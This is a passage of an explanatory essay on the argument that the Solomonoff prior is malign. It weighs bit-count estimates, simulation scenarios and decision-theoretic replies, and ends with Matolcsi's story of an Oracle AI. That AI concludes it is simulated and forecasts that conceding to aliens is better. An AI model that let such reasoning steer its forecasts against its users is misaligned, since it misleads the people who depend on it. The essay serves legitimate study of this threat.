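| Choice of which user to imitate | none | 40 bits |
| Total | 600 bits | 590 bits |

In this example the other world has more complicated physics and starting conditions than ours, but its program is still 10 bits shorter because its output is easier to locate. That makes the malign hypothesis $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as probable as the plain one. If these were the only two hypotheses, the malign hypothesis would have a probability of 99.9%.

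A long record of observations doesn't count against the hypothesis containing agents if the agents have predicted all of it correctly. When two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, their odds stay where they started, here at 1,024 to 1. The same was true of the two sunrise hypotheses, where the ordinary one was more probable because its rival needed extra bits to specify the date.

Xu argues that a malign program can predict the first $N$ bits correctly and then change its behavior without anyone writing the change into it. The program contains some laws and a starting point, and the agents that arise from them decide to be accurate now and deceptive later. This responds to the objection that such a program would seem to need extra bits to specify the change, making it longer than one that keeps behaving the same way. By contrast, a program that predicts the sun will stop rising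 on a certain date has to contain that date, because nothing else in the program would produce it.

This reply seems right that the argument about deleting a clause doesn't apply, because the plain hypothesis isn't the malign program with one clause deleted. But the agents' decisions still affect the total. Christiano points out that if a civilization has a 1 in 1,000 chance of following such a strategy, that adds about 10 bits. In the table, this would cancel the malign hypothesis's whole advantage.

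Xu estimates the length of a malign hypothesis in bytes. A program for the Game of Life takes 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. He uses the smallest figure because agents would concentrate on users whose language can describe the agents' world in a short program. He guesses that a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square, which takes 8 bytes, could be enough to produce intelligent life. He says he isn't an expert, but he cites a 10-cell pattern that can grow forever and a 12-cell pattern that can copy itself in a variant of the game. Specifying which cell to read and how often to read it takes about 2 more bytes. The total is 16 bytes, and he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

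Xu compares this with the information in the observations. By the time someone uses the prior for an important decision, their observations show that their world contains observers, that some of them invented the universal prior, which machine they chose, and what the decision is. Xu guesses that this comes to at least a megabyte, so any program that fits the observations must be at least a million bytes long. The agents' world takes at most 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves plenty of room for details that would make the agents interested in this particular decision.

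The comparison favors the malign hypothesis less than it seems to. A megabyte of raw data can have a complexity of far less than a megabyte, as a string of a million 0s does. If the laws of physics and a pointer generate most of the record, the plain program might be short as well. If much of the record is pure chance, both programs have to include the chance bits, because the agents can't predict them any better. In both cases, the comparison depends on the difference in length between two short programs, not on the size of the raw data. Nobody has written either program, and Xu's estimate for just one of them ranges from 80 to 8,000 bits.

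### The anthropic update

Another reason Christiano and Xu expect the malign program to be the shorter one is that agents who want influence have no use for accurate predictions about places such as the inside of a star. Xu observes that no predictor can beat the universal prior across all possible sequences, so the agents must do badly on some. They can choose sequences that don't matter to them and put all their weight on the rest.

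This concentration is often called the anthropic update, because it uses the fact that the observations belong to a particular kind of observer. Suppose that a world has $2^{60}$ places where a program could read off bits, all equally easy to specify, and that important decision-makers sit at only $2^{20}$ of them. Specifying one decision-maker among all the places takes 60 bits. Agents who imitate only decision-makers need 20 bits to specify the same one, 40 fewer.

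Xu guesses that between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion universes use a version of the prior that gives the agents' world a high weight. By ignoring the others, the agents can put a million to a billion times as much weight on the universes they care about, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that 1 in 1,000 decisions is important, which adds another 10 bits. Xu makes clear that these numbers come from intuition, but the combined gain is large compared with the 10 bits that produced odds of 1,024 to 1 in the table.

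A hypothesis containing agents can take fewer bits because the universal prior treats being an observer as a coincidence. Vanessa Kosoy makes this point in a review published below Xu's post, using a story about a being that wizards summon to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but the physics doesn't explain why it is the summoned one and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. It then works out that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate exactly its point of view. The simulation hypothesis explains who it is in fewer bits than physics plus a pointer to the being, so the being starts serving the simulators.

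Kosoy thinks the problem extends well beyond Solomonoff's prior. In her view, a reasoner is exposed to it if it favors simple explanations, forms hypotheses about its own stream of observations, and is clever enough to work out what simple universes tend to contain. The second condition makes the pointer necessary. A person who assumes that reasoning happens in brains or computers doesn't need to explain why they aren't something else, such as a dust cloud, so hypotheses involving simulators offer them less of an advantage.

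Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to accept the argument as coherent for a similar reason. He had thought that if the universal prior gives significant weight to a simulation, people should too, so there would be no attack. He now thinks that this weight reflects something like a mistake, because the prior assigns low probability to the predictor running on a physical machine. On his analysis, the dispute mostly depends on whether it takes more bits to specify the laws of the agents' world than to point to our planet and the predictor on it. He doesn't know the answer and says the argument isn't obviously flawed, but his guess, if he had to make one, is that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

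A harmless program might also be able to make the anthropic update. It would search possible worlds for streams of data that important decisions depend on, select one, and print it accurately to the end. A critic who debated the post with Christiano gave rough figures for this program and the malign one.

| What the program has to include | Critic's best guess |
|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits |
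| The output hasn't started before they are ready | 18 bits |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 bits, later 25 |
| They decide to send other people's observations | 15 bits |
| They decide to deceive | 5 bits |
| Total for the malign program | 96 bits, later 81 |
| Total for the harmless program | 30 bits |

Even with the lower total, the harmless program is favored by 51 bits, or more than a quadrillion to one. The critic's uncertainty was large, though, with original ranges of 18 to 150 bits for guessing how to control the output and 18 to 100 bits for the harmless program.

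Christiano disagreed on two points. The last two steps before the total add up to 20 bits, so only one civilization in a million would try this, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also thought it extremely likely that a program would need fewer bits to locate something agents had built to be found than to locate "an important prediction". A harmless program that looks for users of the universal prior has to contain a description of the prior, and Christiano expects that to take many more bits than a simple universe does. His reply makes the critic's 51-bit margin doubtful but doesn't supply a better figure.

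### The same physics in both worlds

Wei Dai proposed a variant that removes the hardest comparison, which is between two sets of laws. Wyeth uses "Predictoria" for the world of the person using the prior and "Adversaria" for the world of the manipulators. In Dai's version, as Wyeth quotes it, the two worlds have the same deterministic laws, $P$, and differ only in their starting conditions. Adversaria's civilization has spread through its universe and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. Dai imagines each simulation as a full physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can change crucial events.

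The program for the real Predictoria has length

$$K(P)+K(\text{start}_{\text{Pred}}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to Predictoria}\mid\ldots)$$

and the program for one simulation has length

$$K(P)+K(\text{start}_{\text{Adv}}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the simulation}\mid\ldots)$$

The terms for the laws cancel when the two programs are compared. The simulators and their nanobots add nothing to the length of the second program, because they arise from Adversaria's starting conditions, just as Predictoria's people arise from its own. If the other terms are also about equal, each simulation has about the same weight as the real Predictoria, and together the simulations outweigh it by a trillion to one, an advantage of about 40 bits.

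Dai's assumption about the pointers can hold only if they are about 40 bits or longer. Within any one world, the weights of all possible pointers add up to at most 1, and a trillion equally weighted simulations have to share that total. If the real Predictoria had a 25-bit pointer, the simulations couldn't all have pointers that short. A pointer to one sensor on one planet in a universe like ours is probably far longer than 40 bits, so the assumption is at least possible.

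The variant also requires that civilizations like Predictoria's fairly often turn into civilizations like Adversaria's, but a large number of simulations can make up for a low rate. If one civilization in a million runs a trillion simulations, simulated Predictorias outweigh real ones by a million to one.

Wyeth adds a term that Dai's sum leaves out. To predict what a simulated Predictoria will see, a program must also specify when the simulators intervene, which makes the program longer. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so likely moments for an intervention must become rarer as time passes. Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in the kind of simulation where interventions happen. Wyeth thinks this could take many years and that the threat is greatest around important events.

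Dai has a partial answer. Once an intervention has had its effect, the simulators can shut that simulation down and use its computers to start another from Predictoria's current, undisturbed state. He argues that the simulations' combined weight then doesn't fall relative to the real Predictoria's, however many normal days pass. This maintains the number of simulations whose past matches Predictoria's, but the later ones still need a description of when the intervention happens, so the penalty Wyeth identifies remains.

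### Channels out of the agents' reach

The agents have to control the place where a program reads their world, and the simplest places may be impossible to control. In the Game of Life, one very simple rule is to read a single cell from the first tick onward. By the time agents have evolved, a program using this rule has already output a long string of bits that they did not influence. Most of our own universe is likewise too far away for people ever to affect.

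Xu replies, following Christiano, that the plain hypothesis has the same difficulty. Its program can't start reading at the beginning of the universe either, because the camera didn't exist until 2020. Both programs need a starting time, so that requirement doesn't favor either hypothesis. Xu adds that a large number can have a short description, so specifying a late start may add very little to a program's length.

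That last point may even favor the agents. The number $10^{24}$ takes only a few characters to write, but an arbitrary tick of about that size takes around 80 bits. Agents who plan ahead can begin transmitting at a round number, whereas the people who switched on the camera did so at an arbitrary tick. However, Wyeth reports Abram Demski's worry that the times may be so late that specifying them takes many bits, in which case life in the agents' world would have to evolve fairly quickly.

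Some channels may be too fast for the agents to control. Agents inside the Game of Life might be able to simulate the Earth, but not fast enough to output one prediction per tick. Xu suggests that they could compute all their predictions in advance and broadcast them later at high speed. If physics rules this out for some channels, they would use the simplest one they can control. This is a fair answer to the claim that the agents have no influence at all, but moving to a more complicated channel adds bits, and the argument works only if the total stays below that of the plain hypothesis.

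The agents also never find out whether their messages get through, because nothing in their world depends on which parts of it a program prints. Christiano's critic pointed out that for every program that prints a 1 in some situation there is an equally short one that prints a 0, so the agents can't know which symbol they are sending. Christiano answered that this halves the weight of both the malign hypothesis and the plain one, since a camera's bits could be reversed just as easily.

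Christiano made a similar reply about the agents' ignorance in general. They can be unsure of a channel as long as it is more likely to be the output than a randomly placed camera, whose makers weren't trying to be found by any program. The agents could encode their message in the highest-energy events in their universe, in clumps of matter the size of stars, and in a quadrillion cameras, all at once. Christiano saw two considerations on the other side, though he thought both effects were small. The camera on Earth comes much earlier in its world's history, and that world contains less else for a program to pick out. The agents' deliberate effort plausibly gives them an advantage, but its size in bits is also unmeasured.

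### The effect on a forecast

If the malign hypothesis does end up with a large weight, its effect on any one forecast is easy to calculate. Since the universal prior amounts to a weighted sum over hypotheses, its prediction is an average of theirs, with each one's updated weight. Let $w$ be the share of weight on malign hypotheses. If the other hypotheses give an event a probability of $p$ and the malign ones give it $q$, then the forecast is

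$$P=(1-w)\,p+w\,q$$

Suppose a user asks whether a new computer program will run safely. The ordinary hypotheses give a safe run probability 0.95. The agents in the malign hypotheses want the user to abandon the program, so they predict failure with certainty, which makes $q=0$. If the malign hypotheses have 90% of the weight, the forecast probability of a safe run falls from 0.95 to $0.1\times 0.95+0.9\times 0=0.095$.

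The next table shows how the same forecast depends on the difference in length, assuming for simplicity one hypothesis of each kind.

| Malign program compared with the plain one | Malign share, $w$ | Forecast, $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.001 | 0.949 |
| Same length | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| About 3.2 bits shorter | 0.9 | 0.095 |
| 10 bits shorter | 0.999 | 0.0009 |

A change of 20 bits takes the forecast from almost exactly 0.95 to less than 1 in 1,000. Existing guesses for the individual parts of these programs are uncertain by much more than 20 bits. So the argument doesn't show that 0.95 is wrong, but anyone using the universal prior's actual value here would need to know the sign of a difference that nobody can estimate precisely enough.

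The agents have good reason to predict accurately on questions they don't care about. Then $q=p$, and the forecast is 0.95 whatever the value of $w$. Malign hypotheses could have nearly all the weight without changing the forecast for rain tomorrow, unless something important to the agents depended on it.

A hypothesis containing agents loses weight when the user observes that its prediction was false. If the user runs the program and it works, the hypothesis that gave this outcome a probability of 0 is ruled out. But a user who believes the forecast of 0.095 may never run the program, and so never make the observation that would refute the hypothesis. Similarly, Leike and Hutter's agent expects hell if it breaks a rule, so it always obeys the rule and never tests that expectation.

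One objection is that the agents' efforts would cancel out. Different civilizations want different things, so for any decision, as many might push one way as the other. Xu describes a stronger version, in which the agents foresee the stalemate and don't try.

The weaker version doesn't rescue the forecast. Suppose that malign hypotheses still have 90% of the weight, but half of it predicts failure with certainty and the other half predicts success with certainty. The forecast is then

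$$0.1\times 0.95+0.45\times 0+0.45\times 1=0.545$$

The two sides cancel each other out, leaving the user with a probability near 0.5 instead of 0.95. The user would get 0.95 only if the agents stopped trying to influence the probability, or if their errors averaged out to exactly the ordinary forecast.

Xu gives two reasons to doubt that the competing civilizations would be evenly matched. A hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so on any particular machine the simplest civilization may dominate. Civilizations with different values would also care about different decisions, so each decision may have only one serious contender.

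Even 100 equally powerful civilizations with conflicting aims might find it worthwhile to try. Xu suggests that each could act with a probability of 1%, and so receive a hundredth of the resources in expectation. This estimate is a little too high if they act independently, because each civilization would then act alone only about 0.4% of the time. To get the full 1%, they would need a way to divide the decisions among themselves.

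Xu and Christiano both think the civilizations might coordinate by bargaining, even though they can't communicate. Each would predict what the others would agree to and keep its side of the deal, which is called acausal trade. If such a deal gave one civilization control over the question about the new program, all of the malign weight would push the forecast in the same direction. The forecast would fall from 0.545 back to 0.095 if that civilization wanted the user to abandon the program, or rise to 0.995 if it wanted the user to run it.

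## Conditions the manipulation must meet

Nobody can measure the program lengths in the malign prior argument precisely enough to say which kind of hypothesis has more weight, so critics have turned to other arguments. Some doubt that agents inside a program could work out what to predict. Others expect the error bound, the passage of time or a sensible decision rule to stop those agents from manipulating the prior's predictions.

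### Predicting a prior that nobody can compute

Nostalgebraist's 2024 objection starts from the fact that the universal prior is uncomputable. The agents live in a computable world, so they can't compute the prior or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. Christiano describes them searching other universes for users of the prior, but they must be searching for users of some computable substitute.

nostalgebraist thinks this leaves a gap in the argument. The agents' behavior affects the true prior, because the true prior depends on what their program prints, but they can't calculate which behavior would get them what they want. They may be able to do that calculation for a substitute, but nobody has shown that their behavior affects the substitute.

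Speed is one reason to doubt that it does. A substitute that resembles the universal prior runs many programs, including the one that contains the agents. To see what it will predict, the agents would have to simulate the user's world, the substitute running in that world, and their own world running inside the substitute. Each layer slows the simulation because it includes galaxies and other programs that don't matter. Suppose the innermost copy of their world runs a million times slower than the original. If the substitute reads a bit out of their world at year 1,000, the agents will see this only after a billion years, when they can no longer change what year 1,000 contained.

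The other reason is that a practical method has to produce answers in a finite time, so it must give up on programs that run too long. It might also favor fast programs, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does. If a method simply divides a program's weight by its running time, a program that takes $10^{30}$ times as many steps as its rival loses about 100 bits. Simulating a universe to predict one camera is extremely slow, so practical methods may give almost no weight to the agents' world.

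The best reply is that the agents don't have to run these simulations. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post compares them to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signs of reliability the officials look for and where the other nine are weak, and can exploit this without simulating the government. Another commenter imagines several people who each receive different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. If they are all good at geometry, each can work out which of the others have enough information without modelling their thoughts. Competent agents might predict the conclusions of other competent reasoners in the same way.

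This answers the point about slow simulations better than the point about slow programs. In the discussion of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a commenter couldn't see why a speed prior wouldn't help, since an abstract reasoner would apparently still have to simulate the aliens. The reasoner may be able to skip the simulation, but if the prior penalises running time, a reasoner who gets it right will conclude that a slow program has little weight. However, the plain hypothesis also simulates a whole universe to predict one camera, so a speed penalty lowers the weight of both. The program with the most weight could then be a third one that predicts the camera by shortcuts.

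### Approximations inside approximations

Defenders of the argument can also say that treating the agents' approximation as exact is an ordinary idealization. nostalgebraist answers that some idealizations fail completely. For example, air flowing past a wing forms a very thin layer next to the surface, and a model that ignores this layer because it is thin gets the large-scale forces wrong.

The worry is a regress. The agents approximate the universal prior, and their approximation covers programs containing other agents, who make their own approximation. Each approximation may have to be coarser than the one outside it, and what the outermost agents should do depends on the whole series. nostalgebraist claims only that nobody has checked whether the series converges or whether the errors stay small.

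A commenter replied with the example of chess programs. A program that models its opponent modeling it can't follow the regress to the end, but it still plays quite well if it treats all moves beyond a certain depth as random. The commenter thought the malign prior case was probably similar but wasn't extremely confident.

The same commenter pointed to reflective oracles, which Christiano helped to develop. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering at random when no definite answer would be consistent. Another participant objected that this might leave the agents with nothing to say. If they always do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is a coin flip. Many predictions are consistent if they always do what it predicts, and nothing in the setup selects one. The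 first commenter answered that an oracle that narrows $2^{100}$ possible actions down to 2 still conveys 99 bits. They ended by agreeing that someone would need to build a proper mathematical model.

The regress seems to be a bigger problem for the later part of the agents' plan than for the early part. Until the user acts on a forecast, the agents only have to predict what a camera records in a computable world, which doesn't involve the universal prior. After that, what the camera records depends on the prior, and the agents can no longer predict it exactly. So they could probably prepare one false forecast, but a long campaign of manipulation would be much harder to plan.

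One commenter agreed with nostalgebraist but thought the scenario was confused, not that the argument was wrong. Whether the prior is malign depends on how someone got access to an uncomputable prior, or on what kind of approximation they have, and the scenario usually doesn't specify this.

### What the error bound allows

The universal prior comes with a guarantee about its total error, which might seem to rule out successful manipulation. Suppose that the true source of someone's observations takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits, to describe. This is the figure that Xu guesses for the information in the observations by the time of an important decision. Ignoring the constant, the bound on the expected total squared error is then

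$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\times 8{,}000{,}000\approx 2.8\text{ million}$$

One yes-or-no forecast can add at most 1 to this total. In the earlier example, malign hypotheses lowered the probability of a safe run from 0.95 to 0.095, which adds $0.855^2\approx 0.73$. The bound would allow about 3.8 million forecasts as bad as that one.

The allowance at the time of a decision is usually much smaller, because the 2.8 million covers the predictor's whole life, including the errors it makes while learning ordinary facts. What remains depends on how much weight the true hypothesis has by then. If the malign hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than the plain one, and the plain one is true, the truth has 1/1,025 of the weight. By the dominance argument, the prior then gives everything the user goes on to observe at least 1/1,025 of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The agents could therefore halve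 the prior's probability for the actual outcome on about ten occasions before they used up their lead.

They can't avoid this limit by spreading the deviations across many hypotheses. If each of a trillion simulations deviates at a different moment, each deviation loses only a trillionth of their combined weight, but it also moves the forecast by only about a trillionth.

The agents may need only one false forecast, not ten. In another review below Xu's post, a critic argued that enough data must remove malign agents' influence in any computable world, because any false prediction reduces their weight. The critic added that this guarantee fails when the world responds to the predictor's own outputs, since a world that contains the universal prior isn't computable. On this view, the prior is malign only in particular environments. A respondent gave a simpler account, in which the problem requires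 important decisions on which nobody can get feedback, and agents in the prior who can recognize those decisions.

The critic liked this account and took "feedback" to mean knowing the right answers to enough similar questions. Somebody could then train the predictor on those questions before relying on it. The respondent pointed out that the trainers would also need to find the relevant questions in advance, because the first one they missed could be fatal. A rain forecaster gets feedback every day and can ignore this problem. It is much harder to identify training questions for a one-off, irreversible decision.

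### Induction with a limit on length and running time

Commenters on Wyeth's post argued about a version of the prior that a computer could run. It gives equal weight to every program of some fixed length $N$ that runs for at most $T$ steps. Predictors that need fewer bits still get more weight, because the unused bits can take any value. If $N$ is 100 and a predictor needs only 60 bits, the other 40 are unused, so $2^{40}$ of the $2^{100}$ strings implement it. Its share is therefore $2^{-60}$, much as in Solomonoff's prior.

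The proponent said that the key guarantees survive. Measured in bits, this induction's mistakes exceed those of any predictor that fits within the limits by at most the length of that predictor's shortest program. *Proof idea* sketches such a result but warns readers not to take the sketch too seriously yet. *From SLT to AIT*, a later post, connects a theory of neural network learning with Solomonoff's theory. For the uncomputable version, it shows that total expected error, in bits, stays below the complexity of the process that generates the data plus the surprise that chance would cause even for a perfect predictor. For a bounded, computable version, it proves a weaker bound and finds that the choice of machine still makes only a limited difference.

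Another commenter objected that a limit on running time would usually exclude our universe, because simulating it takes enormous computation. The commenter argued that the programs that met the limit wouldn't correspond to scientific hypotheses, and that a brute-force search would plausibly find a more efficient general learner with its own prior and perhaps its own goals. The limit's proponent was content with any computable predictor that worked, and noted that most science outside particle physics also consists of approximations.

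They also disagreed about program length. The proponent argued that the shortest program for the right predictor will almost never be one that runs a general learner, which then runs the predictor. The critic replied that even a moderately complicated world can easily take more bits to describe than a learner that can figure it out.

The proponent finally appealed to the error bound to rule out programs with goals. The critic answered that such programs also predict very well on average, so their errors would stay well below the bound and they could choose when to make deliberate mistakes.

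The critic is right about the bound, since a limit on total error doesn't determine when the errors happen. But the running-time limit does change which agents are a threat. It probably rules out Christiano's scenario, in which a civilization takes billions of years to evolve inside a simulated universe. A compact learner with its own goals could still fit within the limit, but worrying about that learner depends on a different claim, about what a search through fast programs tends to find.

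### How quickly the fear should fade

If the simulators never intervene, the user should gradually stop expecting them to, because the "pivotal moments" in Wyeth's argument become rarer. For example, fewer than $2^{20}$ programs are shorter than 20 bits, so at most about a million moments can have descriptions that short. Ten years contain about 300 million seconds, so no more than about one second in 300 could qualify. Over a thousand years, that limit falls to about one in 30,000.

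Specifying a later moment takes only slightly more bits. Picking out an arbitrary second takes about 28 bits from a span of ten years and about 35 from a span of a thousand, so waiting a hundred times as long adds only about 7 bits to the description of an intervention. Moments such as the first use of a new technology may have short descriptions however late they come.

In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant worried that no observation could count against a simulation that matches the real world. Another answered that learning starts as soon as the two make different predictions, for instance when a reward that the simulators supposedly promised doesn't arrive. A threat to punish only disobedience can stay credible for longer, because a user who always obeys never finds out whether the punishment is real. The user may also discover a broken promise too late, after handing over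 control in exchange for the promised reward.

The hell prior works as a threat of this kind. Leike and Hutter mention proposals to make AIXI explore more or be optimistic, and exploration would expose a false threat. But a cautious user may have good reasons not to run a new program that, under the prior, will almost certainly fail.

### Whether the prior is making a mistake

All of this assumes that the malign hypotheses are false, but a world that contains many simulations might be a good explanation of what someone sees. Wyeth originally rejected the argument for this reason, since believing in the simulators isn't a vulnerability if they exist.

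He changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat. He now attributes the problem to the prior not accounting for the fact that it runs on a physical system inside the world it is used to predict, which makes an explanation involving simulators seem more probable than it should.

Wyeth compares the result with an argument for the existence of God. According to this argument, it is unlikely that you would be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps another thinking being made the world and takes a personal interest in you, in which case you would have good reason to find out what it wants. Wyeth at first expected Solomonoff's prior to give such reasoning negligible weight on grounds of simplicity, but he now thinks the prior gives it more weight than we might.

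In the invented numbers from the bit accounting, the plain program took 600 bits and the malign one 590, so the odds were about a thousand to one in favor of the malign hypothesis. In a separate example, agents who imitated only decision-makers saved 40 bits compared with a program that could point anywhere. If the assumption that observers are decision-makers were built into the prior, the plain program would also save those 40 bits, falling to 560 while the malign program stayed at 590. The odds would then be about a billion to one against the malign hypothesis.

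Both of Wyeth's views pose a problem for someone who wants the universal prior to define correct credences. On his earlier view, a person who guesses at the prior's value should report the figure that includes the simulators' influence, even if it is 0.095 for a program that everyone expects to work. On his later view, the prior gives the wrong answer, so the standard has to be some corrected version of it. The correction needs a rule for which physical systems count as observers, and people have to choose that rule, just as they have to choose a universal machine.

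A prior can give simulators weight because it assigns low probability to being run on a computer, or because there is real evidence for them. A commenter on Xu's post imagines that the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had exactly the value that simulators would like to simulate. It would then be reasonable to form beliefs about the world by thinking about the simulators, and a repair to the prior should not prevent this.

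### Kosoy's remedy

Kosoy's proposed repair is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of inference for agents that are part of the world they study. Ordinary hypotheses about a stream of observations need "bridge rules" to connect the world they describe to the observer's data, as the pointer does, but hypotheses in her theory don't. Malign hypotheses remain, but they should no longer be vastly shorter than the true hypothesis.

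Her theory could then be combined with a confidence threshold, so that a system acts only when the action is acceptable under every hypothesis with more than a certain share of the weight. A sceptic in the same discussion pointed out that this works only if the true hypothesis is above the threshold. If malign hypotheses have 99.9999999% of the weight, the true hypothesis is about 30 bits behind, and the system would need to consider hypotheses that far down. The sceptic doubted that removing bridge rules would narrow the gap to 30 bits or less.

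The theory's defender replied that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics remain to be explained, and it's hard to see what a malign hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true one doesn't. The defender also suspected that two agents in the same universe who both used the theory would come to agree, but had not proved this or stated it precisely.

Even if the remedy works, it may leave an agent without credences. The defender explained that infra-Bayesian physicalism has no subjective expectations as such, only an equation for evaluating policies. An agent could use that equation to choose well without having a number that corresponds to "I give this 10%".

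### Refusing to be influenced

Some people think that the right decision theory would remove the agents' reason to attack. The agents imitate a user's observations only if they expect to gain influence, so they won't bother if they can predict that the user would never do what they want. One commenter under Wyeth's post argued that, given that the user's policy ignores the agents, the probability that they are simulating the user is zero, so the ordinary hypothesis ends up more probable without any change to the prior.

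The policy resembles a refusal to pay ransoms, which works by making kidnapping unprofitable. It also depends on a decision theory in which agents consider how having a different policy would change other agents' predictions of them. Causal decision theory, in which agents consider only the consequences their actions cause, gives less protection. One participant thought that an agent using it would at least make no bargains with worlds it doesn't believe it is in. Another answered that if such an agent believes 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, obeying has the best expected consequences.

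A critic of the ransom reply objected that every decision theory needs a model of the problem, and that the user's model comes from a prior that may be malign. Nothing marks a hypothesis as malign, so the user may just see a sudden prediction that most of the available actions will end in disaster. The user can't adopt a policy of ignoring false beliefs without being able to tell which ones are false.

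The two sides seem to have different users in mind. Someone who reasons explicitly about the universal prior, as Christiano's users do, can see that a forecast depends on simulators with an agenda and decide to disregard it. A user who only receives a number from a system they can't inspect can't tell when to do this. The user would also have to adopt the policy of disregarding such forecasts before the forecast arrived, and the policy does nothing against agents who predict the user badly or don't respond to incentives.

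nostalgebraist raised a different question about incentives. Suppose that everyone lives in some program and is trying to work out which one. The would-be manipulators are then in the same position as their victims, and they would be better off if nobody corrupted the prior. If they all reason alike, each can treat its own decision to manipulate as a decision to be manipulated, so they should all refrain. Manipulation would make sense only if the universe also contained many naive users who can't do the same to others.

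A commenter who largely agreed thought manipulation might instead be absent because capable agents know about the danger and don't rely on the unfiltered prior. nostalgebraist answered that if nobody manipulates the prior, these agents can trust it unfiltered. Both accounts predict little manipulation as long as naive users are rare. But the commenter thought there could be whole worlds of naive users, and that many humans would do what simulators wanted if they came to believe in the threat.

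### What has been proved

The theorems in this dispute are all about prediction. The universal prior's total expected error is bounded for any computable source, and a weaker bound holds for some computable versions of the prior. Nobody has proved or disproved that malign hypotheses have most of the weight at any important decision. Nor has anyone proved that agents in a computable world could predict the prior's users well enough to mislead them.

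Wyeth lists what the argument requires of the manipulators' world, Adversaria, and of the user's world, Predictoria.

| World | Requirement | Reason or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaria | It is computationally simple | A complicated world has little weight |
| Adversaria | It evolves intelligent life | If a program has to spell out intelligence, pointing to the predictor directly is simpler |
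| Adversaria | Life evolves fairly quickly | Very late times may take too many bits to specify |
| Adversaria | Its inhabitants care a lot about influencing other possible worlds | Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake |
| Adversaria | It has a lot of usable computing power | The inhabitants have to run the simulations |
| Adversaria | It may have to coordinate with similar worlds | Computable worlds may find it hard to reason about each other |
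| Predictoria | It is computable, and preferably simple | Otherwise Adversaria has to run far more simulations |
| Predictoria | Its people can reason about Adversaria | They can probably do so only approximately |

A long list of requirements doesn't by itself make the argument weak, because halving a prior probability lowers it by only one bit. The program's length already accounts for simplicity, which leaves five requirements on Adversaria. If half of all simple worlds met each one, independently, 1 in 32 would meet them all, a reduction of only 5 bits. If 1 in 100 met each, the reduction would be about 33 bits, enough to reverse the 10-bit lead in the invented example. The requirements on Predictoria work differently because they concern the user's own situation. If the user can't reason about Adversaria at all, the threat can't affect what they do.

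Wyeth thinks even a world that met every requirement wouldn't have a drastically higher weight than its rivals and would lose weight over time. His guess that the prior probably isn't malign in practice rests on these judgments, not on a theorem. Charlie Steiner took a similar position in the title of a 2022 post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*, which is listed in the LessWrong index *Malign Prior Arguments*. The respondent who stressed feedback also doubted the problem would matter much in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses, a situation its designers should avoid anyway.

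These are opinions about predictors that people might build. They give less reassurance about the universal prior as a definition of correct credence, because that definition uses the exact prior, which has no limit on running time and no designer to keep the agents out. A person can reasonably expect never to meet a malign predictor and still be unable to tell whether the prior's value for an important question is 0.95 or 0.095.

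## The same argument from counting simulated observers

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the malign prior argument does not depend on Solomonoff's prior, which nobody can compute, or on program lengths, which nobody can measure. In his version, a predictor can go wrong in the same way just by counting how many observers like itself are in simulations.

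### The Oracle's forecast

He tells a story about the Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe if they take a given action. A neighboring alien civilization is demanding territory. People ask the Oracle how likely humanity's President is to approve, ten years from now, of how they handled the crisis, first if they go to war and then if they give in. By any ordinary calculation, approval is more likely if they go to war, because humans would almost certainly win and would lose a great deal by meeting the unjust demands.

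The Oracle then considers whether it is in a simulation. A "solipsist" simulation, which contains only an Oracle and its observations, takes little computation, so there could be millions of them for every real crisis of this kind. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It also finds a reason to run such simulations, since simulators who reward one answer and punish the other can sway every real Oracle that reasons this way. In this scenario, human values are unusual among civilizations and the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators probably favor the aliens. They would show the Oracle a satisfied President after a concession and a dissatisfied one after a war. The Oracle therefore predicts that giving in will please the President more.

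One commenter called the Oracle's belief that it is in a simulation an elementary error. Matolcsi replied that most beings in the Oracle's position are in simulations, and that the Oracle is only reporting what it expects to observe, not chasing a reward.

The forecast needs more than a belief in simulations, though. Suppose ordinary reasoning gives the President a 90% chance of approving after a war and a 20% chance after a concession. Let $w$ be the Oracle's credence that it is in a simulation whose owners will intervene for the aliens. Its forecasts are then

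$$P(\text{approval}\mid\text{war})=0.9(1-w),\qquad P(\text{approval}\mid\text{concession})=0.2(1-w)+w$$

Concession becomes more likely than war when $w$ passes about 0.41. An Oracle could be 99% sure it is in a simulation and still give war a higher probability than concession, 81% to 28%, if it thought only a tenth of simulations were there to manipulate it and the rest would run normally. Matolcsi says he has low confidence in this part of the story, but he is much more confident that the Oracle is in some simulation.

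### Counting by resources

That confidence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003. Let $f$ be the fraction of civilizations like ours that reach technological maturity, and $N$ the average number of simulations of people like their own ancestors that each mature civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the original history, the simulated fraction of all such people is

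$$f_{\text{sim}}=\frac{fN}{fN+1}$$

With $f=0.01$ and $N=1{,}000$, the simulated fraction of observers is 10/11, or 91%. $N$ could be enormous. Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind with less than a millionth of its processing power. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach maturity, almost no mature ones run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one.

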